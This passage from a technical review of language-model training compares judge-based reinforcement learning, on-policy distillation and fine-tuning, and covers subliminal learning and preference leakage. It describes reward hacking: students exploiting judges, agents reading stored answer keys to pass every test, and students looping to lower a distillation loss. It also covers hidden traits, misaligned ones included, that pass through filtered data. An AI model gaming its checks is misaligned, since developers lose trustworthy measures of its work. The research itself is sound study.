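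Liu and colleagues suggest combining several judges or prompts as future work. Using several judges should reduce exploitation that depends on one model's quirks, but their study does not test whether it would also help against more general deception.

### Auditing a judge before training

The table of five judges shows that agreement on ordinary answers is a poor basis for choosing a judge. Liu and colleagues measured this agreement on 738 answers written before the students began to adapt. Trained judges with and without reasoning differed little on this test but affected the students very differently.

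Wang looked for a better predictor of the depth of exploitation. He compared eight candidate measures on the first eight combinations of student and judge, and chose one whose rank correlation with that depth had a magnitude of 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the judge's ability to score correct answers above wrong ones. He then fixed his predictions before training students against three new judges. The result was inconclusive and did not favour the new measure. The original correlation was probably due partly to chance, because he tested so many candidates on only eight combinations.

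An audit can still find specific weaknesses. Wang's smallest judge, with 0.6 billion weights, accepted 97% of wrong answers that had been cut off at the length limit. A developer could discover this before training by testing the judge on unfinished answers. The same audit could include empty, irrelevant and self-praising answers. The exposure experiments showed that how often the student produces each pattern also matters.

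Improving a judge's instructions during the audit has limits. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes systems that repeatedly rewrite a model's prompt without changing its weights. In one system, where a judge rated software quality, agreement with the reference ratings plateaued after six rounds of rewriting the judge's rubric. The only reliable gain came from changing the order in which the judge wrote its output.

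The reference ratings were also weak, because senior engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 software directories and a model tuned to their ratings had supplied the rest. Even with entirely human ratings, a sample of 15 would be too small for a firm conclusion. If a judge agrees with people on 12 of 15 items, or 80%, the 95% interval for its true agreement runs from about 52% to 96%. Choosing the best of several prompts on the same sample inflates the agreement figure further.

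### Rewards that a program can check

Some parts of an answer have an exact test even when its overall quality does not. A program can run code, compare a quotation with its source or count the words. How the developer combines such a check with the judge's score makes a difference. Let *c* be 1 if an answer passes and 0 if it fails, and let *s* be the judge's score between 0 and 1:

$$R_{\text{average}} = \tfrac{1}{2}c + \tfrac{1}{2}s \qquad\qquad R_{\text{gate}} = c \times s$$

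If the reward is the average of the test result and the judge's score, a program that fails its tests but gets a perfect score from the judge earns 0.5, the same as one that passes and gets a 0 from the judge. If the reward is gated on passing the tests, the failing program earns nothing. The student can still learn to exploit the judge with programs that pass.

Wahi applies a similar rule to prompt changes. A judge reviews each proposed change, but a failed mechanical check overrides its approval. The system keeps an approved change only if the measured pass rate does not fall. Wahi presents this as a report from production rather than a controlled comparison, so it shows that the arrangement is workable but not how much exploitation it prevents in weight training. The closest evidence in earlier sections is *Cooper*, which reported that rule-based checks helped reduce exploitation of a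 reward model.

Exact checks can fail too. In one of Wahi's early systems, an optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then gave no ratings, and the program silently substituted a 3 for each missing one. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92 points, because a constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings. Elsewhere, agents read stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68%.

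Rewarding a student for matching known correct answers has another drawback. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the gap between rewards on training problems and held-out problems was much larger with these exact rewards than with a judge. The team does not yet know why. A developer who trains with exact rewards still needs to test the student on problems it has not seen.

### Early stopping on a hidden check

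If quality rises before it falls, a developer can test the student regularly and keep the best version. This requires a test whose content the student can't learn from the reward or the training data. Liu and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on another model for this test. It would be better to compare the student's answers with known correct answers where they exist, and otherwise people could read a sample of the student's answers.

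The sample has to be fairly large. If a student's accuracy is about 73% and its two versions are tested on separate random samples, each sample needs about 1,700 problems to distinguish a fall of 3 percentage points from chance at the usual 95% threshold. Testing both versions on the same problems reduces this number. The developer also needs a fresh set of problems to measure the chosen version, because the highest of many scores is likely to be high partly by luck.

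Signs of exploitation do not necessarily mark the best stopping point. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge was accepting substantially more wrong answers before the accuracy of the training rollouts peaked, so a developer watching only the rollouts could easily stop too late.

Wahi's system raises a warning when the training pass rate improves but the held-out rate does not. It also includes "canary cases", tests that no system can pass without cheating, so a perfect score reveals a cheat. Both methods take few resources to run, but a canary detects only cheating that affects that test.

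### Is a teacher's probability a safer reward?

Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward in on-policy distillation "unhackable" because a low reverse KL always corresponds to behaviour that is desirable "from the teacher model's point of view". But the teacher may be wrong, so behaviour with a low reverse KL may still be undesirable.

In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) tested whether teacher hacking occurs, meaning that a student model moves closer to its teacher but further from the truth. They used an oracle model to represent the truth, trained a teacher on the oracle's answers and a student on the teacher's, then measured the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle.

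Teacher hacking occurred when the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of answers, but not when the teacher or the student generated new answers throughout training. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of the data, and found that more varied prompts or a larger fixed dataset also helped. They also noticed a warning sign that can be detected without the oracle. The student's distance from the teacher at first fell along a regular curve, and teacher hacking began when training departed from that curve.

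These results partly support the lab's claim, since on-policy distillation uses new answers from the student. But Tiapkin and colleagues acknowledge that a student that starts closer to the truth than its teacher will get worse by imitating the teacher. In the Tsinghua experiment described earlier, distillation from a weaker teacher similarly erased a student's gains in mathematics.

*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that during on-policy distillation on mathematics problems, the share of rollouts with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%. One student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the teacher also assigns a high probability to another repetition. Sixteen repetitions reduced the KL divergence between the two models by a factor of 63, and when the teacher continued text that already contained a loop, it kept repeating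 in 93% of cases.

A repetitive loop can lower the average divergence of a bad answer. If the student's first 1,000 tokens have an average divergence of 0.05 and it then writes 9,000 repetitive tokens with an average of 0.0004, the average over the whole answer falls to about 0.005, although the answer has become useless. The total divergence does not fall, and a complete calculation would also penalize the student for entering a loop that the teacher would rarely enter by itself. But a method that grades each token separately does not penalize that early choice for the repetition that follows. Yu and colleagues conjecture that the loops arise from this interaction between the student's text and the teacher's predictions.

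Their remedy, TIDE, trains only on the positions where the two models differ most. For tokens that the student overproduces, it replaces the usual advantage *a* with

$$h(a) = 2\left(e^{a/2} - 1\right)$$

which can never fall below −2. For the wrong sum in the earlier example, the advantage changes from −4.09 to −1.74. TIDE also raises the probability of tokens that the teacher favours and the student rarely writes. In the experiment with the greatest mismatch between student and teacher, average accuracy was about 20% with TIDE and 6.9% without it, and answers averaged 7,294 tokens instead of 22,395.

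A student's growing agreement with its teacher does not always mean that the student is improving. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) reports its highest task success, 0.539, for the method with the lowest student–teacher agreement, though that method used about three times as many teacher tokens as the others. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that common on-policy algorithms can fail when the student cannot represent the teacher exactly. A developer using on-policy distillation therefore needs to check accuracy, answer length and repetition separately from the KL divergence.

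## What does a student inherit besides the intended skill?

A student can pick up traits of its teacher that are unrelated to the skill a developer is trying to transfer. Some are visible in the teacher's text, such as the ChatGPT style that earlier students copied without ChatGPT's competence. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can even acquire a trait from text that shows no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning.

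### A preference for cats, learned from numbers

The best-known experiment uses lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it in these steps:

1. A model receives a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of every conversation, which says that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues short lists of three-digit numbers.
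3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student starts from the same model, without the instruction about cats, and trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies with SFT.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

When the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned with a rank-8 LoRA, the share of its answers containing "cat" rose from 9.5% to 39.0%. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect consistently in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, but in Qwen it appeared for only four animals. Traits also passed through program code and written reasoning, and they included both harmless preferences and misaligned behaviour.

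The original team could not find the trait in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that language-model judges failed to detect it, as did a model given the lists as examples in its prompt. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect, so the signal cannot consist only of certain numbers appearing more often than usual.

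### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a student moves towards its teacher whatever inputs it trains on. Suppose both start from the same weights, and one small training step has changed the teacher's weights by $\Delta_T$. The student then takes a step of its own to bring its output for some input closer to the teacher's. Let *J* be the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. The two models' outputs differ by about $J\Delta_T$, so a gradient step of size η on half the squared difference is

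$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step points partly towards the teacher's whenever the teacher's change affects the output for that input at all, and it never points away. If the teacher's step lowered some loss, such as a loss for failing to name cats, the student's step lowers that loss too, at least to a first approximation.

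A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how this happens. Its number output is *a* + *b*, and its tendency to name cats is *b*. The teacher's step raises *b* by 1, so the teacher's number output also rises by 1. Training the student on that number output with a step size of 0.5 raises *a* and *b* by 0.5 each. The student now matches the teacher's number output and has acquired half of the teacher's added tendency to name cats. If the student started from a different base model whose number output was *a* − *b*, the same training would raise *a* by 0.5 and lower *b* by 0.5, so the student would name cats less often.

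The proof covers a single small step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof guarantees the direction of the student's first update but not of later ones. Real fine-tuning takes hundreds of steps, usually with an optimiser that rescales the change to each weight, and it trains on sampled tokens instead of the teacher's exact outputs. The cat experiment departs even further from the theory because its teacher differs from the student only in its system prompt. The two have the same weights, so $\Delta_T$ is zero.

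*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested subliminal learning over many training steps. The small network had ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using the first ten. The student started with the weights the teacher had before training and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

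The student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition in 78% of steps. The alignment was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but it caused the transfer. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, the student matched the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy fell to 10%. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion mathematically in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. The guarantee breaks down over many steps because the weights drift and other examples interfere, but part of the helpful term remains.

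*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how a system prompt can act like a weight change. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal vectors to shift its behaviour. The instruction to love cats acts much like such a vector, and fine-tuning on numbers the teacher generates gives the student a similar one. When the team cancelled the vector in the teacher but left the instruction in place, the numbers it generated no longer passed on the trait. Adding a fixed vector has the same effect as changing a few weights, so the prompted teacher is closer to the case the theory describes.

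The vector also helps predict which traits transfer. For four of 16 animals, adding the vector to the untrained Qwen model never made it name the animal, and none of the four transferred to a student. But the vector doesn't fully explain the transfer, since removing the student's vector eliminated only somewhat more than half of its new behaviour.

### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is a by-product of LoRA. They trained Qwen students at many ranks and measured how often the answers contained the teacher's animal:

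| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

Each preference was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank, and none transferred with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three open models. The effect also depended on the system prompt. The rank-8 cat student named cats 39.0% of the time with the default system prompt used in its training, which identifies it as Qwen, but only 2.6% of the time with an empty one. Turning off the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

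These experiments cannot explain the strongest original results. OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so nobody outside the company can vary the LoRA rank or check whether the service uses LoRA.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes the finding about middling ranks. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 replies, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

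The two teams therefore agree that full fine-tuning transfers little from a dataset of this size, but they disagree about why. Feng and colleagues think that anything that constrains the update encourages transfer, perhaps because a general preference for cats is a simpler change than many separate habits with numbers. They found support for this when they penalised large weights in a rank-256 adapter. Without the penalty, it had barely acquired the preference, but with it, the adapter acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 adapter, or more strongly. More data had a similar effect, and eventually even full fine-tuning passed on the trait, though it needed orders of magnitude more replies than a rank-2 LoRA.

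This is good evidence that the effect is not a LoRA artifact, although the percentages may be higher than a developer would see. For each setting, Feng and colleagues reported the learning rate that produced the strongest trait among students that still wrote coherently, whereas a developer would choose the one that works best for the intended task.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports an experiment consistent with both sides. AI agents found the same peak at intermediate ranks, but they restored the cat preference at rank 128 by training only the first 14 layers, which is another way to constrain the update.

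Other penalties can have the opposite effect. Liminal training initially penalises the student for moving its output probabilities away from the original model's, then gradually removes the penalty. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this substantially reduced transfer in models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and preserved much of the intended learning. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, liminal training only lowered accuracy from 55% to 49%. Liminal training constrains outputs, while Feng and colleagues' main penalties constrain weights, which might explain why their effects differ. But Feng and colleagues also found more transfer with a stronger KL penalty in DPO, which also constrains outputs, so a developer can't assume that a given penalty will help.

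### Related traits

A student may acquire a neighbour of the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, animal, city or tree and measured how training changed the student's preference for every alternative. For a teacher with trait *z*, the gain of an answer *z′* is

$$SL(z, z') = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln \frac{P_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{P_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}\right]$$

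averaged over ten questions *q*, such as "What's your favorite color?" Suppose a teacher prefers emerald, and its student's probability of answering "emerald" rises from 0.1% to 0.3% while "green" rises from 5% to 20%. The gains are 1.1 and 1.4, so green gains more.

The main comparison covered 30 traits in each of 30 settings. In 678 of the 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of those, at least one of the traits that gained more came from the same group as the teacher's, such as the same family of hues. The pattern persisted when Zhao and Zhong compared final probabilities instead of gains. They used only open models, with teacher and student built from the same base model.

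Hadley and Gultepe found that adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student strengthened the transfer of traits through numbers, by a factor of 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model. They conclude that the link between a trait and its numbers is close to random, so a teacher that loves lions and one that loves tigers need not produce similar lists. But Zhao and Zhong found that when two traits shifted a Qwen teacher's outputs in similar ways, training on one tended to raise the other. The link therefore probably has some structure, since an arbitrary one would not obviously produce groups of related traits.

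A student can inherit the subject of a teacher's preference without inheriting whether the teacher liked or disliked it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. The direction did carry over for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

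### Traits that pass through a judge

A model can pass on a preference without writing any of the training text. In logit-linear selection, a method that Feng and colleagues also tested, a model only chooses examples from an existing set of preference pairs. Each pair has a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, and its score is

$$w = \ln\frac{T(y^+ \mid x, s)}{T(y^- \mid x, s)} - \ln\frac{T(y^+ \mid x)}{T(y^- \mid x)}$$

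where *s* is a system prompt that sets a preference. A pair scores highly if the system prompt makes the model lean more towards the preferred answer. Training with DPO on the highest-scoring pairs can give the student the preference in *s*, although other people or models wrote every answer.

Judge models have biases, including a tendency to score their own answers higher. In training, such a judge rewards a student for writing like the judge. Unlike in the cases of judge exploitation described earlier, the student doesn't have to exploit a mistake, because the bias favours a general writing style.

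The bias extends to the judge's students. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where the judge and the model that wrote the training data are the same model, belong to the same family, or descend one from the other. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. The team fine-tuned a separate copy of a student on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the copies against each other.

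Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*, and let $\bar W_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$. The preference leakage score for two models is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - \bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6% over two benchmarks. If both judges were equally biased, each would pick its own student in about 62% of comparisons, and the other judge would pick that student in 38%.

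The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. This does not show that either model is unbiased, because the score measures disagreement between two judges and would not detect a bias they share. Nor does it show which judge is closer to the truth. Leakage was greater in smaller students and in those with more synthetic text in their training data, and it mainly affected subjective questions.

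Preference leakage could affect some results in earlier sections. Chi and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to score students trained on outputs from GPT-5-Chat, a model from the same family. Both of their training methods used the same teacher, so a bias towards that family would probably inflate both scores. This makes the gain over the untrained student harder to trust than the difference between the two methods.

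### Filtering, a different base model and testing

Filtering the text removes open mentions of a trait but can't remove a signal that nobody knows how to recognise, and it can fail even when the filter has a specific target. In a related effect called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions. Suspicious answers are then removed using rules and a language-model judge told which preference to look for, but the student still acquires the preference. Later readers could often find subtle traces of it in the remaining text.

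A developer could instead use the student model itself to search the data. Hadley and Gultepe found that the weight updates the student would get from training on the numbers were correlated with the teacher's steering vector. They showed this for teachers biased with such a vector, which is not how a trait would normally arise.

Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's prevents most of the transfer through numbers. Feng and colleagues still found weak transfer between base models, and phantom transfer crosses between models more readily, probably because of those subtle traces. Changing the base model also has drawbacks. In the experiments described earlier, students have often learned better from related teachers, and self-distillation and merging specialists normally depend on a common origin. To reduce preference leakage, the developer needs a judge unrelated to the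 teacher, whatever the student's base model.

Testing after training can detect a trait from any source, but only if the questions bring it out. Many of the student models in Feng and colleagues' experiments answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and everyday answers. The tests should use the system prompt the student will have when deployed and cover related traits. They also need a comparison student trained on text from an unbiased teacher, because *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found that even training on such text can shift preferences. The same experiments showed traits appearing and fading during training, so a single test at the end can miss them.

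Amjith and colleagues developed a "weight lens" for identifying a student's traits without asking the student questions or having access to its training data. It converts the student's LoRA update into the words that the update makes more likely. The method identified the trait of nearly every student they trained, but those traits were animals, colours, patterns, art styles and everyday objects, all of which have short names. It might not reveal a trait without a short name, such as a tendency to give careless advice.

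## How do these methods compare with ordinary fine-tuning and distillation?

A developer who accepts the risk of inherited traits still has to choose a training method. The table compares the main methods with ordinary SFT on human-written examples. The ceilings it lists are typical outcomes, not strict limits.

| Method | Source of training outputs | Density of feedback | Access needed | Main cost | Ceiling | Typical failure |
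|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human data | People | Every token | No second model | Writing the examples | Quality of the examples | Forgetting, exposure bias |
| SFT on teacher text | Teacher | Every token | Teacher's text | Generating the text and training on it | The teacher, or somewhat higher with a good filter | Style without competence, exposure bias |
| Reinforcement learning with exact checks | Student | One number per rollout | Correct answers or a test program | Rollouts | What the student can find by sampling | No successes to learn from |
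| Reinforcement learning with a judge | Student | One number per rollout, sometimes built from a rubric | Judge's text | Rollouts and judging | The judge's ability to recognise quality | Judge exploitation |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Every token | Teacher's probabilities and the same tokens | Rollouts, grading, and a trained teacher | The teacher | Incompatible teacher, repetitive loops |
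| Generated weight changes | Teacher or dataset, while the hypernetwork trains | Every token in that training, none afterwards | Student's weights | Training the hypernetwork | Often below direct fine-tuning | Lost detail, unexpected side effects |

### What the same improvement costs

The best-known comparison of compute use is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team started with a student of 8 billion weights that had already trained on a teacher's outputs. They trained it further on mathematics and programming questions, once with reinforcement learning and once with on-policy distillation. A GPU hour is one processor working for an hour.

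| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gained more than reinforcement learning on every test in a tenth of the time. But the team gives no breakdown of the hours, and the total appears to exclude training the teacher, a stronger model from the same family. If training the teacher took another 17,920 hours, the first distilled student would take 19,720 hours in total, more than reinforcement learning alone. Two students would take 21,520 hours, compared with 35,840 for two reinforcement learning runs. Song and Zheng note that a developer can spread the time spent training a teacher over several uses.

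The Qwen team also measured the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left this share unchanged at 90.0% for AIME 2024 and 83.3% for AIME 2025, while distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. The team concludes that distillation gave the student new reasoning ability. But each contest has only 30 problems, so the difference is one problem per contest.

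Thinking Machines Lab replicated the distillation result with the student that it had brought to 60% on AIME 2024 through SFT. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using some 77,000 prompts. The lab compared the compute with that of reaching 70% through more SFT. These are its figures, in units of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations:

| Method | Student's compute | Teacher's compute |
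|---|---|---|
| More SFT (extrapolated) | 15 | 34 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.82 | 0.84 |

If the teacher's text already exists, fine-tuning requires compute only to train the student on it, and distillation reduces compute by a factor of 15/(0.82 + 0.84), or about 9. If the teacher still has to write the text, the factor is (15 + 34)/(0.82 + 0.84), or about 30. When the text exists, the lab expects distillation to reduce processor hours by a factor of about 18, because a teacher can grade many tokens in parallel.

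The lab relied on the log-linear extrapolation described earlier instead of running the larger SFT job, so the factors of 9 and 30 are only as accurate as that estimate. It also took the reinforcement learning result from the Qwen team and assumed that this run had used about as much compute as the extrapolated SFT. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B, but the lab counted the compute of the larger model. This overstates the compute used for distillation. On the other hand, none of the figures include training the teacher.

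Another of the lab's experiments suggests how much that omission can matter. The lab trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than ten steps. Because distillation also worked with shorter rollouts and smaller batches, the lab estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning, although the teacher still had to be trained first. In the lab's interpretation, reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, and the copy can learn that strategy without repeating the search.

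Distillation can also work with very few prompts. In another test, the lab trained a student on a single calculus problem for 20 steps of 256 rollouts each, and the student came close to its teacher's score on AIME 2024. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, repeating one prompt often leads the model to memorise the final answer.

### Judge or teacher?

A developer who can get only text from a strong model can use it to write answers or to judge the student model's answers. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) compared these two uses on about 46,000 prompts from conversations people had shared online.

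At the time, many developers used GPT-3.5's answers for SFT and GPT-4's preferences for the next stage. The team reproduced this setup by running SFT on 10% of the prompts and DPO on the rest. Each preference pair contained one answer from the SFT teacher and one from the student. For comparison, the team trained other students on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, without preferences. GPT-4 then compared each student's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

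Sharma and colleagues ran SFT on GPT-3.5's answers and then trained the models on GPT-4's preferences. For most base models, the second stage raised the win rate by more than 10 points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat this two-stage method for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the SFT answers and the preferences, training on the preferences added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4, and they conclude that nearly all the gain came from the judge being a stronger model than the SFT teacher.

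The evaluation should have favoured the students trained on preferences, since the same model with the same instructions supplied the preferences and judged the results. PPO, which trains on the student's new answers, added at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO, although the researchers had little compute for tuning PPO.

A simulation in which a model chooses among 100 answers illustrates a possible limit of training a student on preferences between its own answers. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. The training improves the student, but the student's samples include almost no answers as good as the teacher's, so there are almost none to reinforce. Copying the teacher avoids this problem.

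The argument applies less well to human feedback because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, so their preferences may convey a higher standard than their examples. A language model can usually write a good answer easily, and comparing two answers may take more compute than writing one because the model has to process both.

Later experiments only partly support the conclusion. In Hong and colleagues' ROPD experiment, one Qwen model was both teacher and judge, and training on its rubrics worked far better than SFT on its text, so a weak SFT teacher cannot explain the difference. But on general prompts, Ma and colleagues found only a modest advantage for adversarial distillation over SFT on the same teacher's text, which is closer to what Sharma and colleagues would predict. Neither experiment repeats Sharma and colleagues' comparison with newer models,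 so it is uncertain whether their result still holds for general instructions. Their result is still a good reason to include SFT on the judge's own answers as a baseline in any test of AI feedback.

### Forgetting and its repair

Fine-tuning a model on new material can damage skills it already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Thinking Machines Lab encountered this when it tried to build an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model, either on the documents alone or on a mixture with 30% chat data, which consisted of Qwen3-8B's own answers to general prompts.

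To repair the damage, the lab ran on-policy distillation on the general prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. This stage did not use the documents. The lab measured knowledge with questions about the documents and instruction following with a standard test called IF-eval:

| Model | Document questions | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
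| After training on 70% documents and 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The repair restored four of the six points that the mixture had lost on IF-eval. The knowledge score also rose five points. Perhaps the mixed training had taught the model facts that it then had trouble expressing, but the lab did not test this.

No mixture of documents and chat data kept the original IF-eval score, and LoRA learned less from the documents while still damaging instruction following. Even SFT on a model's own answers lowered its score. The lab suggests that this happens because each batch differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so the weights move a little. The stored answers then no longer match what the model would write, and further training on them is off-policy. In on-policy distillation, the teacher stays fixed, so training corrects the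 student when it drifts.

Developers of large models use the same kind of repair. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how the developers of GLM-5 trained it in several reinforcement learning stages, then distilled from an earlier version to recover skills that had declined during those stages.

### Does on-policy training forget less?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning on mathematics, chemistry and software tool use. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model with different settings and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. Among versions that learned the new task equally well, those trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

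The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, measured as a KL divergence:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y P_0(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P_0(y \mid x)}{P_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $P_0$ is the model before fine-tuning, and *x* is a prompt from the new task, so a developer can estimate the risk of forgetting without testing every old skill. A curve based on *D* accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier.

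Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 40% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Reinforcement learning might raise both rates in proportion, to 79.2% and 19.8%. SFT on examples that use only method B might change them to 1% and 98%. Both resulting models succeed 99% of the time, but *D* is 1.61 after reinforcement learning and 3.20 after SFT. Reinforcement learning tends to find the solution nearer to the original model because it builds on answers that the model already gives.

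SFT can also find the nearer solution if it has the right examples. In the image task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on outputs from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

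*Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy data. It also reports that approximately on-policy data can be enough, because SFT caused substantially less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass. This would take less compute than generating answers at every step. This finding does not contradict the lab's result with a model's own answers, since SFT could still have caused some forgetting.

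In the more recent *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) dispute the role of on-policy data, arguing that comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning change too many things at once. They distilled 8-billion-weight Llama teachers into 1-billion-weight students and separately varied the source of the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

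The learning rate affected forgetting far more than whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. At the lower rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. When the researchers tried more learning rates on an arithmetic task, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison. The best accuracy on the new tasks was almost the same, at 73% with the teacher's text and 72% with the student's.

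The direction of the KL divergence had a clearer effect on accuracy. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% in every configuration, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and worked better on the student's own (on-policy) text. On-policy text did help students solve harder versions of the arithmetic task, but this advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

These findings may be compatible with those of Shenfeld and colleagues. In distillation, the teacher sets the target, so the student moves towards much the same behaviour whether it or the teacher writes the text, whereas in reinforcement learning the student can converge on whichever correct answers are closest to its own. If so, on-policy text matters for forgetting mainly when the training signal allows more than one solution. The newer study also used small students, so its results may not carry over to larger ones.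 For a developer who sees forgetting during distillation, a lower learning rate is still worth trying first, because it takes much less compute than generating new rollouts throughout training.

### Can a student surpass its teacher?

The loss in on-policy distillation is lowest when the student matches its teacher, so training does not push the student to surpass it. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of this limit. The teacher was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters that had become good at mathematics or programming through reinforcement learning. The student had 8 billion parameters but no such training.

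| Model | Average of four mathematics contests | Average of three programming tests |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Smaller teacher | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Student after on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Student after W2S-OPD | 51.8 | 60.9 |

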